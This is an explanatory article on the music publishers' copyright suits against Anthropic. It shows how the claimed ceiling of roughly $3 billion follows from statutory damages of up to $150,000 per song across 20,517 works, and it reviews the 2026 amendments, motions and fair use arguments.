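# How the music publishers' suit against Anthropic reaches $3 billion in statutory damages

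## The two lawsuits and the law of statutory damages

*Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* is the name of two copyright lawsuits in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In both, music publishers accuse Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, of copying their songs without a license. The publishers filed the second on 28 January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it covers more than 20,000 works and seeks over $3 billion. Anthropic contests the claims, and no court has awarded any of that money.

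The $3 billion is the most that US law would allow if every song on the publishers' lists qualified for damages at the top rate. These would be statutory damages, which a court may award for each infringed work, within limits set by the Copyright Act, without proof of the owner's actual loss.

### The parties and what a publisher owns

Nineteen companies brought the January 2026 case (No. 5:26-cv-00880): Concord Music Group, sixteen companies in the Universal Music Publishing Group, and two ABKCO companies. They sued Anthropic and two of its founders, Benjamin Mann and Dario Amodei, its chief executive. Judge Eumi K. Lee, who was already hearing the publishers' older case, found the two related on 18 February 2026 and moved the new one to her own docket (Lee, 2026, *Related Case Order*).

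Under US law, a song's words and music form a musical composition, which has a separate copyright from any recording of it. Record companies usually own the recordings, while music publishers own or control the compositions under contracts with songwriters. Publishers make their money by licensing the compositions, and they pay songwriters a share of the fees. Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) describes licenses for recordings, films, advertisements, songbooks and lyrics websites, and recent ones that Universal's publishing group granted to two AI music companies, Udio and KLAY. Because lyrics are part of the composition, a company can infringe a publisher's copyright by copying the words alone.

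The publishers allege two main kinds of copying. First, they say that Anthropic torrented millions of books in 2021 and 2022 from pirate libraries, which are websites that offer unauthorized copies, and that hundreds of those books contained the publishers' songs. Torrenting means downloading through BitTorrent, a file-sharing method in which the downloader usually also uploads pieces to others. Second, they say that Anthropic copied lyrics to train newer versions of Claude and that Claude reproduces lyrics in its answers. The publishers bring only the torrenting claim against Amodei and Mann personally. Further claims against Anthropic concern infringement by Claude's users and the removal of copyright management information (titles, authors' names and copyright notices), for which the law provides separate statutory damages. On 4 November 2026 Lee dismissed claims against Anthropic and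 Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

### Why there are two suits

The publishers filed the first suit in Tennessee on 18 October 2023, alleging that Anthropic had used the lyrics of 500 songs, later 499, in training and that Claude repeated them to users. The docket in Justia's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC* shows that the case was transferred to California in June 2024. In July 2025 a different judge, William Alsup, described Anthropic's torrenting in an order in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by book authors. The publishers then asked Lee to let them add torrenting claims, and the songs in the torrented books, to the first suit. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Second Amended Complaint* (2025) argued that Anthropic had concealed the torrenting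 during more than a year of discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Anthropic's *Defendant's Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Second Amended Complaint* (2025) replied that the publishers had known of the allegations about pirated books since August 2024, when they cited them to the court as a reason to keep their case separate from *Bartz*. Lee sided with Anthropic from the bench on 8 October 2025, saying, "I don't see any diligence in terms of exploring this theory," as Miller (2025) reported in *Anthropic won't face US claims over shadow libraries from music publishers*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Music Firms Threaten Anthropic With New Suit Including Piracy Claim* (2025), the publishers had already warned that they would bring a separate action if she refused, and they did so with the January 2026 complaint.

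Anthropic won the motion, but the publishers then filed a second, much larger lawsuit. Anthropic's lawyers had objected in August 2025 that the publishers might add "thousands" of songs to the 499. The new complaint lists more than 20,000. The great majority are unrelated to torrenting, because the publishers also sued over Claude models that Anthropic had trained and released since the first suit. Anthropic later asked Lee to put the second suit on hold indefinitely. She declined in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026), reasoning that the second suit raises claims and theories absent from the first.

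### Fair use

Anthropic argues that its training was fair use, a US defense that makes some unlicensed copying lawful. Courts decide fair use case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market. A defendant who succeeds has not infringed and owes no damages for that use. Anthropic told Fortune that training generative AI is "a transformative fair use" and cited *Bartz*, where Alsup had held the same.

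Alsup's view does not bind Lee, because both sit on the same trial court. She called it "an open question" whether training on copyrighted material is infringement or fair use, and refused the publishers a preliminary injunction partly for that reason, in an order quoted on Barry Sookman's blog (2025). She heard argument on the fair use defense in the first suit on 21 October 2026 but did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that she described Anthropic's fair use arguments as "slippery" at a hearing nine days later. The publishers also contend that the torrenting was itself infringement, whatever Anthropic did with the books afterwards. If they are right, a ruling for Anthropic on training would not defeat the torrenting claim.

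### Section 504(c), step by step

A court considers damages only after the copyright owner has proved infringement and the defenses have failed. Section 504 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code then lets the owner choose either actual damages plus any additional profits the infringer made, or statutory damages.

The owner may claim actual damages, meaning its proven loss, plus any profits from the infringement not already counted in that loss. To establish those profits, the owner has to show only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer must then prove its expenses and any part of the profit that came from something other than the copied work. Because people mostly use Claude for things other than song lyrics, the main dispute would probably be over these deductions.

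The owner may instead claim statutory damages under subsection (c). It cannot recover both kinds of damages, but it can present both to the jury and choose between them at any time before final judgment. The comment in *17.37 Copyright—Damages—Statutory Damages*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, notes that judges may therefore need to instruct a jury on both measures. In their complaint, the publishers keep both options open.

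A copyright owner who elects statutory damages gets one award per work. The award covers "all infringements involved in the action", so the number of copies doesn't matter. If Anthropic downloaded a song, uploaded it and then trained three models on it, the publishers could still collect only once for that song in that case. Several owners of one song don't each get an award. Defendants who are jointly liable for infringing a song share a single award, but defendants who infringed it separately can each owe one. All the parts of a compilation, such as a songbook, count as one work for this purpose, which could matter a good deal for the songs that Anthropic took from songbooks.

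The amount for each work then depends on the infringer's state of mind:

| Finding | Who must prove it | Range per work | Range for ten works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringement, with no special finding | Owner | $750 to $30,000 | $7,500 to $300,000 |
| Willful infringement | Owner | $750 to $150,000 | $7,500 to $1.5 million |
| Innocent infringement | Infringer | $200 to $30,000 | $2,000 to $300,000 |

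Willful infringement is, roughly, infringement committed knowingly or with reckless disregard of the owner's rights. Proof of willfulness raises the upper limit on damages but leaves the lower limit at $750, and a jury that finds willfulness may still award an amount within the ordinary range. An innocent infringer is one that did not know, and had no reason to believe, that its acts were infringing. A court must cancel statutory damages if the infringer reasonably believed its copying was fair use, but this exemption covers only nonprofit schools, libraries and archives, their employees, and public broadcasters, not commercial companies.

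Congress has raised these amounts twice since it passed the current Copyright Act in 1976. The original ordinary range was $250 to $10,000, with a maximum of $50,000 for willful infringement. Amendments that took effect in 1989 doubled those figures, and in December 1999 Congress set today's ordinary range and the $150,000 maximum.

If a company copies the lyrics of ten songs onto its servers a hundred times each, it faces at most ten awards, because the law allows one award per work, however many copies were made. Without any finding about its state of mind, the company owes between $7,500 and $300,000. If the jury finds that it infringed only four of the songs willfully, the upper limit is four times $150,000 plus six times $30,000, or $780,000. If the company took all ten songs from one songbook and the court treats the songbook as the work, there is a single award of at most $150,000,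 even if the infringement was willful.

Registration can also reduce the number of works that count. An owner cannot recover statutory damages for a work it registered with the US Copyright Office after the infringement began, unless it registered the work within three months of first publication. If two of the ten songs fail that test, the ordinary range falls to between $6,000 and $240,000. The publishers allege that every song on their lists is registered. Anthropic will presumably want to check, because in the first suit it complained that the publishers had struggled to document the content and registration of even the 499 songs.

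### Who sets the amount

Section 504(c) provides for an award "as the court considers just", but since the Supreme Court decided *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* in 1998, either side has been able to insist on a jury. A judge had ordered Elvin Feltner, a television station owner, to pay $20,000 for each program broadcast without permission, $8.8 million in all. Feltner argued that the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trial in civil cases, entitled him to have a jury set the amount, and the Court agreed. The jury then awarded $72,000 per work, more than $31 million, for the same acts (Samuelson and Wheatland, *Statutory Damages in Copyright Law*, 2009). In the second suit, the publishers have asked for a jury.

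Jurors in California would probably hear something close to the Ninth Circuit's model instruction, which lists six factors they may consider:

- the revenue the copyright holder lost through the infringement;
- the profits the defendant earned from it;
- the need to deter future infringement;
- the need to penalize the infringer;
- the circumstances of the infringement;
- whether the infringement was intentional.

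The Copyright Act contains no such list of factors. The jury instruction does not weight or rank them, and its comment describes the jury's discretion as wide, limited only by the statutory minimum and maximum. Because the factors include deterrence and punishment, an award can lawfully go well beyond any provable loss. Much of the publishers' complaint bears on these factors, including the license fees Anthropic never paid and its reported valuation of $350 billion. The valuation is weaker evidence than it looks under the profits factor, because it does not measure profit and little of it may come from lyrics, but a lawyer could still use it to argue that a small award would deter nobody.

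### Why the law asks for no proof of loss

Losses from copyright infringement are often real but hard to measure. The owner may not sell in the market where the infringer operates, the infringer may keep poor records, and proving the loss may cost more than the owner would recover. Samuelson and Wheatland trace modern statutory damages to the Copyright Act of 1909, when Congress replaced an older penalty, by then a dollar for each infringing sheet of paper, with a range of damages meant mainly to compensate owners in that position. The publishers likewise allege that the scale of Anthropic's copying makes the financial damage "effectively impossible to measure". Statutory damages are also meant to deter infringement. In *F. W. Woolworth Co. v. Contemporary Arts* (1952), the Supreme Court allowed them for that purpose even where the infringement had caused no injury and earned no profit.

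Few other countries have a similar remedy. Samuelson and Wheatland do not object to statutory damages as such, but they argue that US law gives "scant guidance" about where between $750 and $150,000 an award should fall, and that the results are often arbitrary and sometimes grossly excessive. One of their examples is *Feltner*, where only the decision-maker changed between the two awards. The wide range is partly deliberate. The House committee that reported the 1976 Act wrote that it wanted to give courts clear directions on money and also "reasonable latitude" to fit the award to the case. A wide range does little harm when a suit concerns one photograph or song. The top of the range is always 200 times the bottom, but the gap in dollars grows with each work in the suit. Samuelson and Wheatland expected the most excessive awards in suits likely to involve many works, including suits against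 technology developers.

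## From 20,517 songs to $3.08 billion

The publishers attached two lists of songs to their January 2026 complaint, and nearly all of the headline figure comes from the longer one. Exhibit B lists 20,517 musical compositions that Anthropic allegedly copied to train Claude and that Claude allegedly reproduces in its answers. The most a court can award for one work is $150,000, so the calculation is short:

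20,517 works × $150,000 = $3,077,550,000

In the prayer for relief, the list of requests that closes the complaint, Concord Music Group and the other publishers ask for statutory damages of "up to $150,000 per work infringed", but they do not state the $3.08 billion total. They ask for legal fees and interest in addition to any damages.

The $3 billion figure comes from a statement the publishers gave to the press on the day they filed. *UMG sues Anthropic for $3bn over ‘brazen’ copyright infringement of 20,000+ songs* (2026), from the trade news site Music Business Worldwide, quotes them as suing over more than 20,000 songs, "with potential statutory damages of more than $3 billion". Billboard received a statement with the same figure, according to *Shadow Library Strategy strikes again* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI lawsuits. The figure matches 20,000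 songs at $150,000 each, which is how Music Business Worldwide explained it in a later article. Many headlines described the "potential" damages as damages the publishers are "seeking". That is partly fair, because the publishers ask for up to the maximum, but they leave the amount to the jury.

Exhibit B lists only 517 songs more than the 20,000 needed to reach $3 billion at the maximum award. If the publishers failed to prove ownership, timely registration or copying for more than 517 of the songs, the maximum for that list would fall below $3 billion. Even if all 20,517 counted, the jury would have to award an average of about $146,220 per song to reach $3 billion.

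### What is on each list

Exhibit A, the torrenting list, has 714 works, including "Wild Horses", "Sweet Caroline" and "Radioactive". For this list, the publishers rely on the catalogs of the two pirate libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror. They say the catalogs show hundreds of songbooks, such as *The Best Songs Ever* and an Elton John greatest hits collection, among the roughly seven million books Anthropic downloaded. At $150,000 each, the 714 works come to $107.1 million.

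The evidence for Exhibit B is less direct, because Anthropic has not disclosed exactly which texts it trained its newer models on. The publishers infer the copying from datasets they say Anthropic uses. These include The Pile, a public collection of text with captions from 173,651 YouTube videos, some of them music videos, and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that includes pages from the lyrics websites Musixmatch, LyricFind and Genius. The publishers also allege that Anthropic buys printed songbooks and scans them. They want the court to make Anthropic identify the lyrics it trained on, which would test the list song by song. The inference is probably strong for famous songs, whose words appear all over the web, but it may be weaker for some of the lesser-known songs that a list of 20,517 must include.

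Only the torrenting claim relies on Exhibit A. The publishers use Exhibit B for the other claims, which cover training, Claude's answers, infringement by Claude's users, and the removal of copyright management information. Even if no song is on both lists, Exhibit A accounts for about 3.4% of the combined ceiling.

Many news reports blurred this distinction. PPC Land reported that Anthropic had downloaded more than 20,000 compositions using BitTorrent, and Çelebi (2026), in *Music publishers sue Anthropic over illegal torrenting of 20,000 songs*, made the same mistake in the headline. Small (2026) wrote in Entrepreneur that the publishers accused Anthropic of having "illegally downloaded" more than 20,000 songs, as did TechCrunch in a passage quoted by Currier (2026). That wording is easier to defend, since the publishers do allege that Anthropic downloaded lyrics in datasets such as The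 Pile, but most readers will have taken it to mean piracy. The press statement made the confusion more likely, because it opened with songs "taken from notorious pirate sites", then turned to AI training, and gave one total for everything. The trade publication Music Business Worldwide reported both counts correctly in January, but its August article *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit* (2026) described the $3 billion as a claim over torrenting.

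The difference matters most for fair use. If the publishers win on torrenting but lose on training and everything else that depends on Exhibit B, they could recover at most $107.1 million in statutory damages, about 3.5% of the headline figure. The same limit applies to Amodei and Mann, whom the publishers sue only over torrenting, provided that they and Anthropic are jointly liable for the same songs.

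### Whether the lists overlap

The publishers do not say in the complaint whether any song is on both lists. If none is, the suit covers 21,231 works and the ceiling is $3,184,650,000. If all 714 songs in Exhibit A are also in Exhibit B, the suit covers 20,517 works and the ceiling is $3,077,550,000, because a song that Anthropic both torrented and used in training still draws only one award of at most $150,000.

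Press descriptions do not settle whether the two lists are separate. IPWatchdog's *Music Publishers File New Piracy Suit Against Anthropic Alleging Mass Torrenting* (2026) called the works in Exhibit B "additional", which suggests that they are, but the reporter may have used the word only to join two numbers. In August, Music Business Worldwide put the total at "roughly 21,000 works". That looks like the sum of the two lists, but 20,517 also rounds to 21,000.

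Some overlap seems likely. The songs that the publishers name from Exhibit A are big hits with lyrics that are easy to find online, and it would be odd if a list of more than 20,000 songs used in training included none of them. Anthropic denies having used the torrented books to train its commercial models, but that would not keep a song off Exhibit B, since Anthropic could have copied the same lyrics from a website. The uncertainty about overlap amounts to $107.1 million, or about 3% of the total, and "more than $3 billion" is correct as a ceiling either way.

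### The same songs at lower rates

The choice of rate affects the total far more than the overlap does. The table applies the four limits in section 504(c) to each list, assuming the publishers prove infringement of every song on it.

| Rate per work | What the rate is | Exhibit A (714 works) | Exhibit B (20,517 works) | Both, if no overlap (21,231 works) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for innocent infringement | $142,800 | $4.1 million | $4.2 million |
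| $750 | Minimum otherwise | $535,500 | $15.4 million | $15.9 million |
| $30,000 | Maximum without willfulness | $21.4 million | $615.5 million | $636.9 million |
| $150,000 | Maximum for willful infringement | $107.1 million | $3.08 billion | $3.18 billion |

If a jury found that Anthropic infringed every song in Exhibit B, it could lawfully award anything from $15.4 million to $3.08 billion, depending on whether it found the infringement willful and how severe it wanted to be. Without a finding of willfulness, the maximum would fall by four-fifths, to $615.5 million.

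The $200 row is mostly theoretical. The Copyright Act gives no weight to a claim of innocence when the infringer had access to published copies with a proper copyright notice, and the publishers say the songbooks carried copyright information.

The jury could apply different rates to the two lists. It might find, for example, that the torrenting was willful but that Anthropic honestly believed its training was lawful. The ceiling would then be $150,000 for each song in Exhibit A and $30,000 for each of the rest. That comes to about $723 million if the lists are separate and about $701 million if Exhibit B contains all of Exhibit A. Either way, most of the money comes from the training list, even at a fifth of the rate, because it is so much longer.

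### Copyright management information

The publishers also demand a second set of statutory damages, which the usual $3 billion calculation does not include. Section 1202 of Title 17 forbids intentionally removing copyright management information (CMI) when the person removing it knows or should know that this will help or hide infringement. Section 1203 lets the owner claim between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation, and the publishers ask for up to $25,000.

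Their main allegation concerns the way Anthropic prepares web pages for training. Developers can extract a page's main text with a tool that discards surrounding material such as the footer, where websites usually put the copyright notice. In the complaint, Concord Music Group and the other publishers describe internal chats from May and June 2021 in which Mann and another Anthropic founder, Jared Kaplan, compared several of these tools. The two concluded that jusText left in too much "useless junk". An employee cited a page where jusText had kept the footnotes, the copyright owner's name and a "© 2019" notice, while another tool, Newspaper, had removed them all. The publishers treat the exchange as proof that Anthropic meant to remove copyright notices. It does suggest that people at Anthropic saw that the notices were disappearing. It is weaker evidence of why they chose the tool, because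 footers contain plenty of other text that is useless for training. In August 2026 Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the CMI claim.

The publishers tie this claim to Exhibit B. With one violation for each of its 20,517 works, the range is:

- at $2,500 per violation, $51.3 million;
- at $25,000 per violation, $512.9 million.

If the publishers could collect the maximum for both infringement and CMI, Exhibit B would be worth about $3.59 billion.

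The $512.9 million figure is much less certain than the $3.08 billion because it assumes one violation per song. Under section 504, a court counts songs, so copying the same song again adds nothing. Section 1203 instead sets damages per violation, without defining the term or limiting the owner to one violation per song. The publishers allege that Anthropic removed copyright information when it cleaned web pages, when Claude reproduced lyrics without credits, and in the course of torrenting. They also say that Anthropic trains each new Claude model from scratch on a newly copied body of text. If a court counted two violations per song, the maximum would double to about $1.03 billion. But if it decided that running an extraction tool once over an entire dataset was a single violation, the maximum for that run would be $25,000, however many songs the dataset contained.

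### The first suit and its $75 million

The publishers' first suit had a far lower ceiling, which Music Business Worldwide put at about $75 million. The same formula gives $74.85 million for that suit's 499 works at $150,000 each. The second suit's ceiling is about 41 times as high because it lists about 41 times as many songs at the same maximum rate.

Other publishers have used the same rate. BMG sued Anthropic in March 2026 over 493 compositions, which would make its ceiling about $74 million. Sony and Warner sued later that year over what Fortune reported as "thousands" of songs. They asked for up to $150,000 per song, or $150 million for every thousand songs, and up to $25,000 for each removal of copyright management information (CMI).

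The first suit, which covers 499 songs, already raises the question of whether training on lyrics is lawful, so the publishers did not need 20,517 songs to get an answer. The longer list increases the money at stake and presumably the pressure on Anthropic to settle. It also adds work for the publishers, who must be ready to prove their rights in each song. The second claim is smaller than the first relative to Anthropic's value. Music Business Worldwide gave the company's valuation as about $5 billion in October 2023 and $350 billion in January 2026. The maximum damages were therefore about 1.5% of Anthropic's value when the publishers filed the first suit, and about 0.9% when they filed the second.

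The $3 billion excludes the first suit. Concord Music Group (2026) and the other publishers said in a February 2026 court filing that the two cases involve "distinct transactions and events in many respects". If the publishers won the maximum in both, the total would be between $3.15 billion and $3.26 billion, again depending on the overlap between Exhibits A and B. The same song could in principle receive an award in each case, because the statute's limit of one award per work applies within a single action. Anthropic would very likely object to paying twice for the same song.

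### Whether the counts can change

The publishers describe both lists as "illustrative and non-exhaustive" and say they own or control millions of compositions. So $3.08 billion is the ceiling for the songs now in Exhibit B, and the publishers could try to add more. Exhibit A looks easier to extend. When the publishers first tried to bring torrenting claims, in August 2025, they said LibGen held "over a thousand illegal copies" of sheet music, according to Bloomberg Government's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025). One such copy may be a book of dozens of songs. But the publishers would have to prove ownership, registration and copying for every song they added, as they must for the songs already listed.

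The publishers added no works in their first round of amendments. Concord Music Group's *First Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed on 6 April, has the same 714 and 20,517 works and the same maximum rates. The publishers added two Claude models that Anthropic had released in February, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and dropped one of their two claims over infringement by Claude's users. Neither change affected the ceiling, because the one-award rule prevents additional models from raising it and the remaining claims covered the same songs.

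The publishers had filed a second amended complaint in the second suit by August 2026. Music Business Worldwide described it as covering roughly 21,000 works, which is consistent with unchanged lists but too imprecise to rule out small changes. The publishers also filed a second amended complaint in the first suit in May 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic I Second Amended Complaint* (2026), but only the complaint in the second suit is relevant to the $3 billion.

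## What the 2026 rulings and amendments did to the total

The publishers amended their second complaint twice in 2026, and in November Judge Lee dismissed some of the claims that remained. None of this appears to have lowered the $3.08 billion ceiling, because the publishers still accuse Anthropic of copying all 20,517 songs in Exhibit B to train Claude. But if Lee rules that training on lyrics is fair use, the ceiling could drop to $107.1 million. That question is now before her in the first suit.

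### The amended complaints

The first amended complaint, which Concord Music Group and the other publishers filed on 6 April, contains five claims:

| Claim in April 2026 | Defendants | Songs | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement by torrenting | Anthropic, Amodei, Mann | Exhibit A (714) | Amodei asked Lee to dismiss it against him |
| Direct infringement in training and in Claude's answers | Anthropic | Exhibit B (20,517) | Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss the part about answers |
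| Contributory infringement by torrenting | Amodei, Mann | Exhibit A | Neither defendant's August motion attacked it |
| Vicarious infringement, over Claude's users | Anthropic | Exhibit B | The publishers withdrew it |
| Removal of copyright management information (CMI) | Anthropic | Exhibit B | Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss it |

Contributory infringement means inducing or helping someone else to infringe. In January the publishers brought that claim against Anthropic over what Claude's users did with the songs in Exhibit B. In April they brought it against Amodei and Mann instead, over the torrenting of the songs in Exhibit A. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026) attributes the switch to a recent Supreme Court ruling that contributory infringement requires intent, and to newly unsealed testimony in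 *Bartz*. The publishers now allege that Mann torrented books from LibGen in June 2021, that other employees torrented from Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022, and that Amodei directed and approved both.

The maximum statutory damages stayed the same because other claims already covered every song on both lists. But the change gave the publishers a second way to hold the two founders personally liable for the songs in Exhibit A.

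Vicarious infringement means profiting from someone else's infringement while having the right and ability to stop it. In April the publishers decided to give up this claim and the contributory claim in the first suit. Lee pointed out in a 24 April order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the vicarious claim in the second suit rested on "nearly verbatim allegations", and she told both sides to discuss withdrawing it too. The publishers then dropped it with her approval and filed a second amended complaint, according to the music site AI Musicpreneur. She dismissed the claim without prejudice, so they could try to bring it back.

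The ceiling again stayed the same, and the list of works probably did too. PayAuthors, a site that tracks copyright suits against AI companies, still gives the number of works as 20,517 in *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026), its account of Anthropic's response to the new complaint.

Lee's April order may have more effect on how the court handles such a long list. She asked the parties whether they could litigate some "prioritized or representative works" first and defer the rest. The deferred songs would remain in the suit, so the maximum damages would not change, but a verdict on the sample would give both sides a per-work rate to bargain over. If a jury awarded $10,000 for each sample song, for example, the parties would probably start to value Exhibit B at about $205 million.

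She also raised a problem of ownership. The parties had told her that the songs in BMG's suit overlap with those in the publishers' two cases, and Anthropic suggested that BMG and the publishers might disagree about who owns them. Such a dispute would have little effect on the ceiling. BMG sued over 493 songs, and even if all of them were in Exhibit B and the publishers lost every one, the remaining 20,024 songs would have a ceiling of just over $3 billion. Many songs also have several writers with different publishers, so BMG and the publishers may both own shares of a song, which would then still count toward the total.

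### The August motions

On 3 August Anthropic and Amodei each filed a motion to dismiss, which asks a judge to reject a claim because it would fail even if the alleged facts were true. Anthropic challenged the CMI claim and the output claim, the part of the direct infringement claim about lyrics in Claude's answers.

Anthropic's lawyers argued that the publishers had listed some 21,000 works without "even a single example" of an answer that infringed one. Music Business Worldwide reported that the lawyers wanted the output claim dismissed permanently because the publishers had already had years to find an example. Examples may be scarce partly because an agreed order in the first suit has required Anthropic since January 2025 to maintain guardrails intended to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics. The publishers allege that Claude still reproduces them and that users can easily get around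 the guardrails.

Anthropic responded to the CMI claim by arguing that the law forbids removing copyright management information from a complete work, but not from part of one. The work here is the whole composition, both words and music, and Anthropic said the publishers had never alleged that it possessed complete compositions. The argument is stronger for lyrics copied from websites than for songbooks, which usually print the music too.

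Amodei asked Lee to dismiss only the direct torrenting claim, not the contributory one. His lawyers said that the publishers had alleged "zero facts of any unlawful copying" by him, and that their allegations described contributory infringement at most. According to PayAuthors, the publishers replied on 31 August that a chief executive who authorizes or directs copying is directly liable for it. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* reports that the publishers called the defendants' arguments "thin challenges".

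Neither Anthropic nor Amodei asked Lee to dismiss the training claim or the torrenting claim against the company, so even if they had fully won both motions, the maximum statutory damages would still have been $3.08 billion.

### What Lee dismissed in November

On 4 November Lee dismissed claims against both Anthropic and Amodei, with permission to amend. Part of the case almost certainly survived, although Law360's broad description of the dismissed claims, that the two "ripped off lyrics from over 20,000 songs", might suggest otherwise. Judges rarely dismiss claims that no defendant has challenged. Amodei had challenged only the claim of direct infringement by torrenting, so he presumably defeated that one. Anthropic had challenged the output and CMI claims, and presumably defeated at least one of them.

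Even if Lee dismissed all three claims, the publishers lost little of the $3 billion, because Amodei still faces the contributory claim over the same 714 songs and the total never included the CMI damages.

The output claim does not raise the maximum damages, because each song qualifies for only one award. The training claim alone keeps all 20,517 songs in the calculation, though a jury might well choose a lower amount if it hears only about training.

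If the training claim failed, the output claim would be the only infringement claim left for most songs in Exhibit B, since an answer that reproduces a song's words might infringe even if the training was lawful. The publishers would have to prove it song by song. A hundred proven songs would bring at most $15 million in statutory damages, and Anthropic's motion suggests that the publishers had not yet identified one.

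The publishers may find the CMI claim harder to repair. On 16 September the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Lee, upheld the dismissal of CMI claims about an AI coding model in *Doe v. GitHub*. Anthropic cited the decision to her in the first suit a day later, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

### The fair use motions in the first suit

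Both sides in the first suit have asked Lee for summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. The publishers filed their motion on 23 March 2026. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), they want her to hold that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of all 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's outputs, and that neither was fair use.

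Anthropic filed its own motion on 20 April. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic says that it trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works, that the lyrics came in with ordinary web text, and that the use was transformative. It cites *Bartz* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case in which authors sued over AI training.

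Much of the dispute concerns the effect on the market for the songs. Anthropic says the publishers cannot count the fees they might have charged for training licenses as market harm. The usual reasoning is that almost any fair use would look harmful if the owner could count the missing fee for that same use. Anthropic also cites Universal Music Group's statement to investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". The remark is awkward for the publishers, but the company was reassuring investors about its royalties as a whole, which shows little about the market for lyrics in particular.

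In the second suit, Concord Music Group and the other publishers say that AI companies can and do license songs, so Anthropic's copying without payment lowers the price of every license. They also say that people who get lyrics from Claude don't visit the licensed websites that pay the publishers, and that Claude can write endless new lyrics that compete with human songwriters. The publishers quote an internal memo in which Amodei predicted that AI training would become an "increasingly extractive concentrator of wealth" in fields including music.

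The argument about competing lyrics is potentially the strongest, because it doesn't require Claude to have reproduced any particular song. On this argument, *Kadrey* is a mixed precedent for Anthropic, because Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta after the authors offered too little evidence of such competition, but he thought the argument could succeed in other cases with better evidence. According to EconoTimes, Lee heard argument on competing work at the October hearing.

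On outputs, Anthropic says that the person who prompts Claude for lyrics is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the examples in the case. If Lee agrees, the publishers will have a further problem, because in the first suit they have given up their contributory and vicarious claims, the usual way to hold a company liable for what its users do.

At the first of two October hearings, on 21 October, Lee appeared open to the fair use defense, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She said that AI-produced "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, and asked how to "slice and dice" the scope of the case. At the second, on 30 October, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue, Law360 reported. She may be preparing to rule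 separately on training and on different kinds of output. ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists her opinion as still to be announced.

A decision in the first suit would formally cover only that suit's 499 songs and the older Claude models. It would probably also settle the training question in the second suit, at least until an appeal, because the same judge would hear much the same arguments about the same company. The losing side could try to show that the facts differ in the second suit. The publishers allege, for instance, that Anthropic trained its newer models partly on scanned printed songbooks. Lee could also find that important facts are in dispute, deny both motions and leave the question for a trial.

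### What each outcome would be worth

The table gives the range of statutory damages in the second suit, from $750 to $150,000 per song, depending on which claims succeed. It assumes the publishers prove their rights in every song, and it leaves out the CMI claim and Claude's answers.

| Training | Torrenting | Songs that count | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infringement | Infringement | 20,517 to 21,231 | $15.4 to $15.9 million | $3.08 to $3.18 billion |
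| Infringement | Claim fails | 20,517 | $15.4 million | $3.08 billion |
| Fair use | Infringement | 714 | $535,500 | $107.1 million |
| Fair use | Claim fails | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The outcome in the third row would match Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* that the training was fair use but Anthropic's library of pirated books was not. The publishers would then have a strong reason to lengthen Exhibit A, but they would need 20,000 torrented songs in all to get back to $3 billion.

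### Defenses against the torrenting claim alone

Anthropic has two possible defenses that apply mainly to torrenting, so at most $107.1 million is at stake between them. Anthropic did not seek dismissal of the torrenting claim on either ground in its August motion.

Section 507(b) of the Copyright Act requires an owner to sue within three years after a claim accrues. The alleged downloads from LibGen took place in June 2021 and those from Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022, and the publishers sued in January 2026. If the three years began on the day of each download, the publishers sued about nineteen months late over LibGen and about six months late over Pirate Library Mirror.

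Courts in the Ninth Circuit, however, start the three years when the owner discovered the infringement or reasonably should have. The publishers say that they learned of the torrenting from Alsup's ruling in July 2025 and that Anthropic had concealed it. Under this rule, Anthropic would have to show that they should have known by 28 January 2023, three years before they filed this suit and almost nine months before their first suit against the company. Anthropic has argued that they knew of the piracy allegations in August 2024, and Lee faulted their diligence in the first suit, which began in October 2023, but both dates are too late to help Anthropic.

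The Supreme Court could still reject the discovery rule. In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), it held that a copyright owner with a timely claim can recover damages no matter how long ago the infringement occurred, but it assumed that the discovery rule was valid without deciding whether it was. Anthropic may do better to preserve the issue for appeal.

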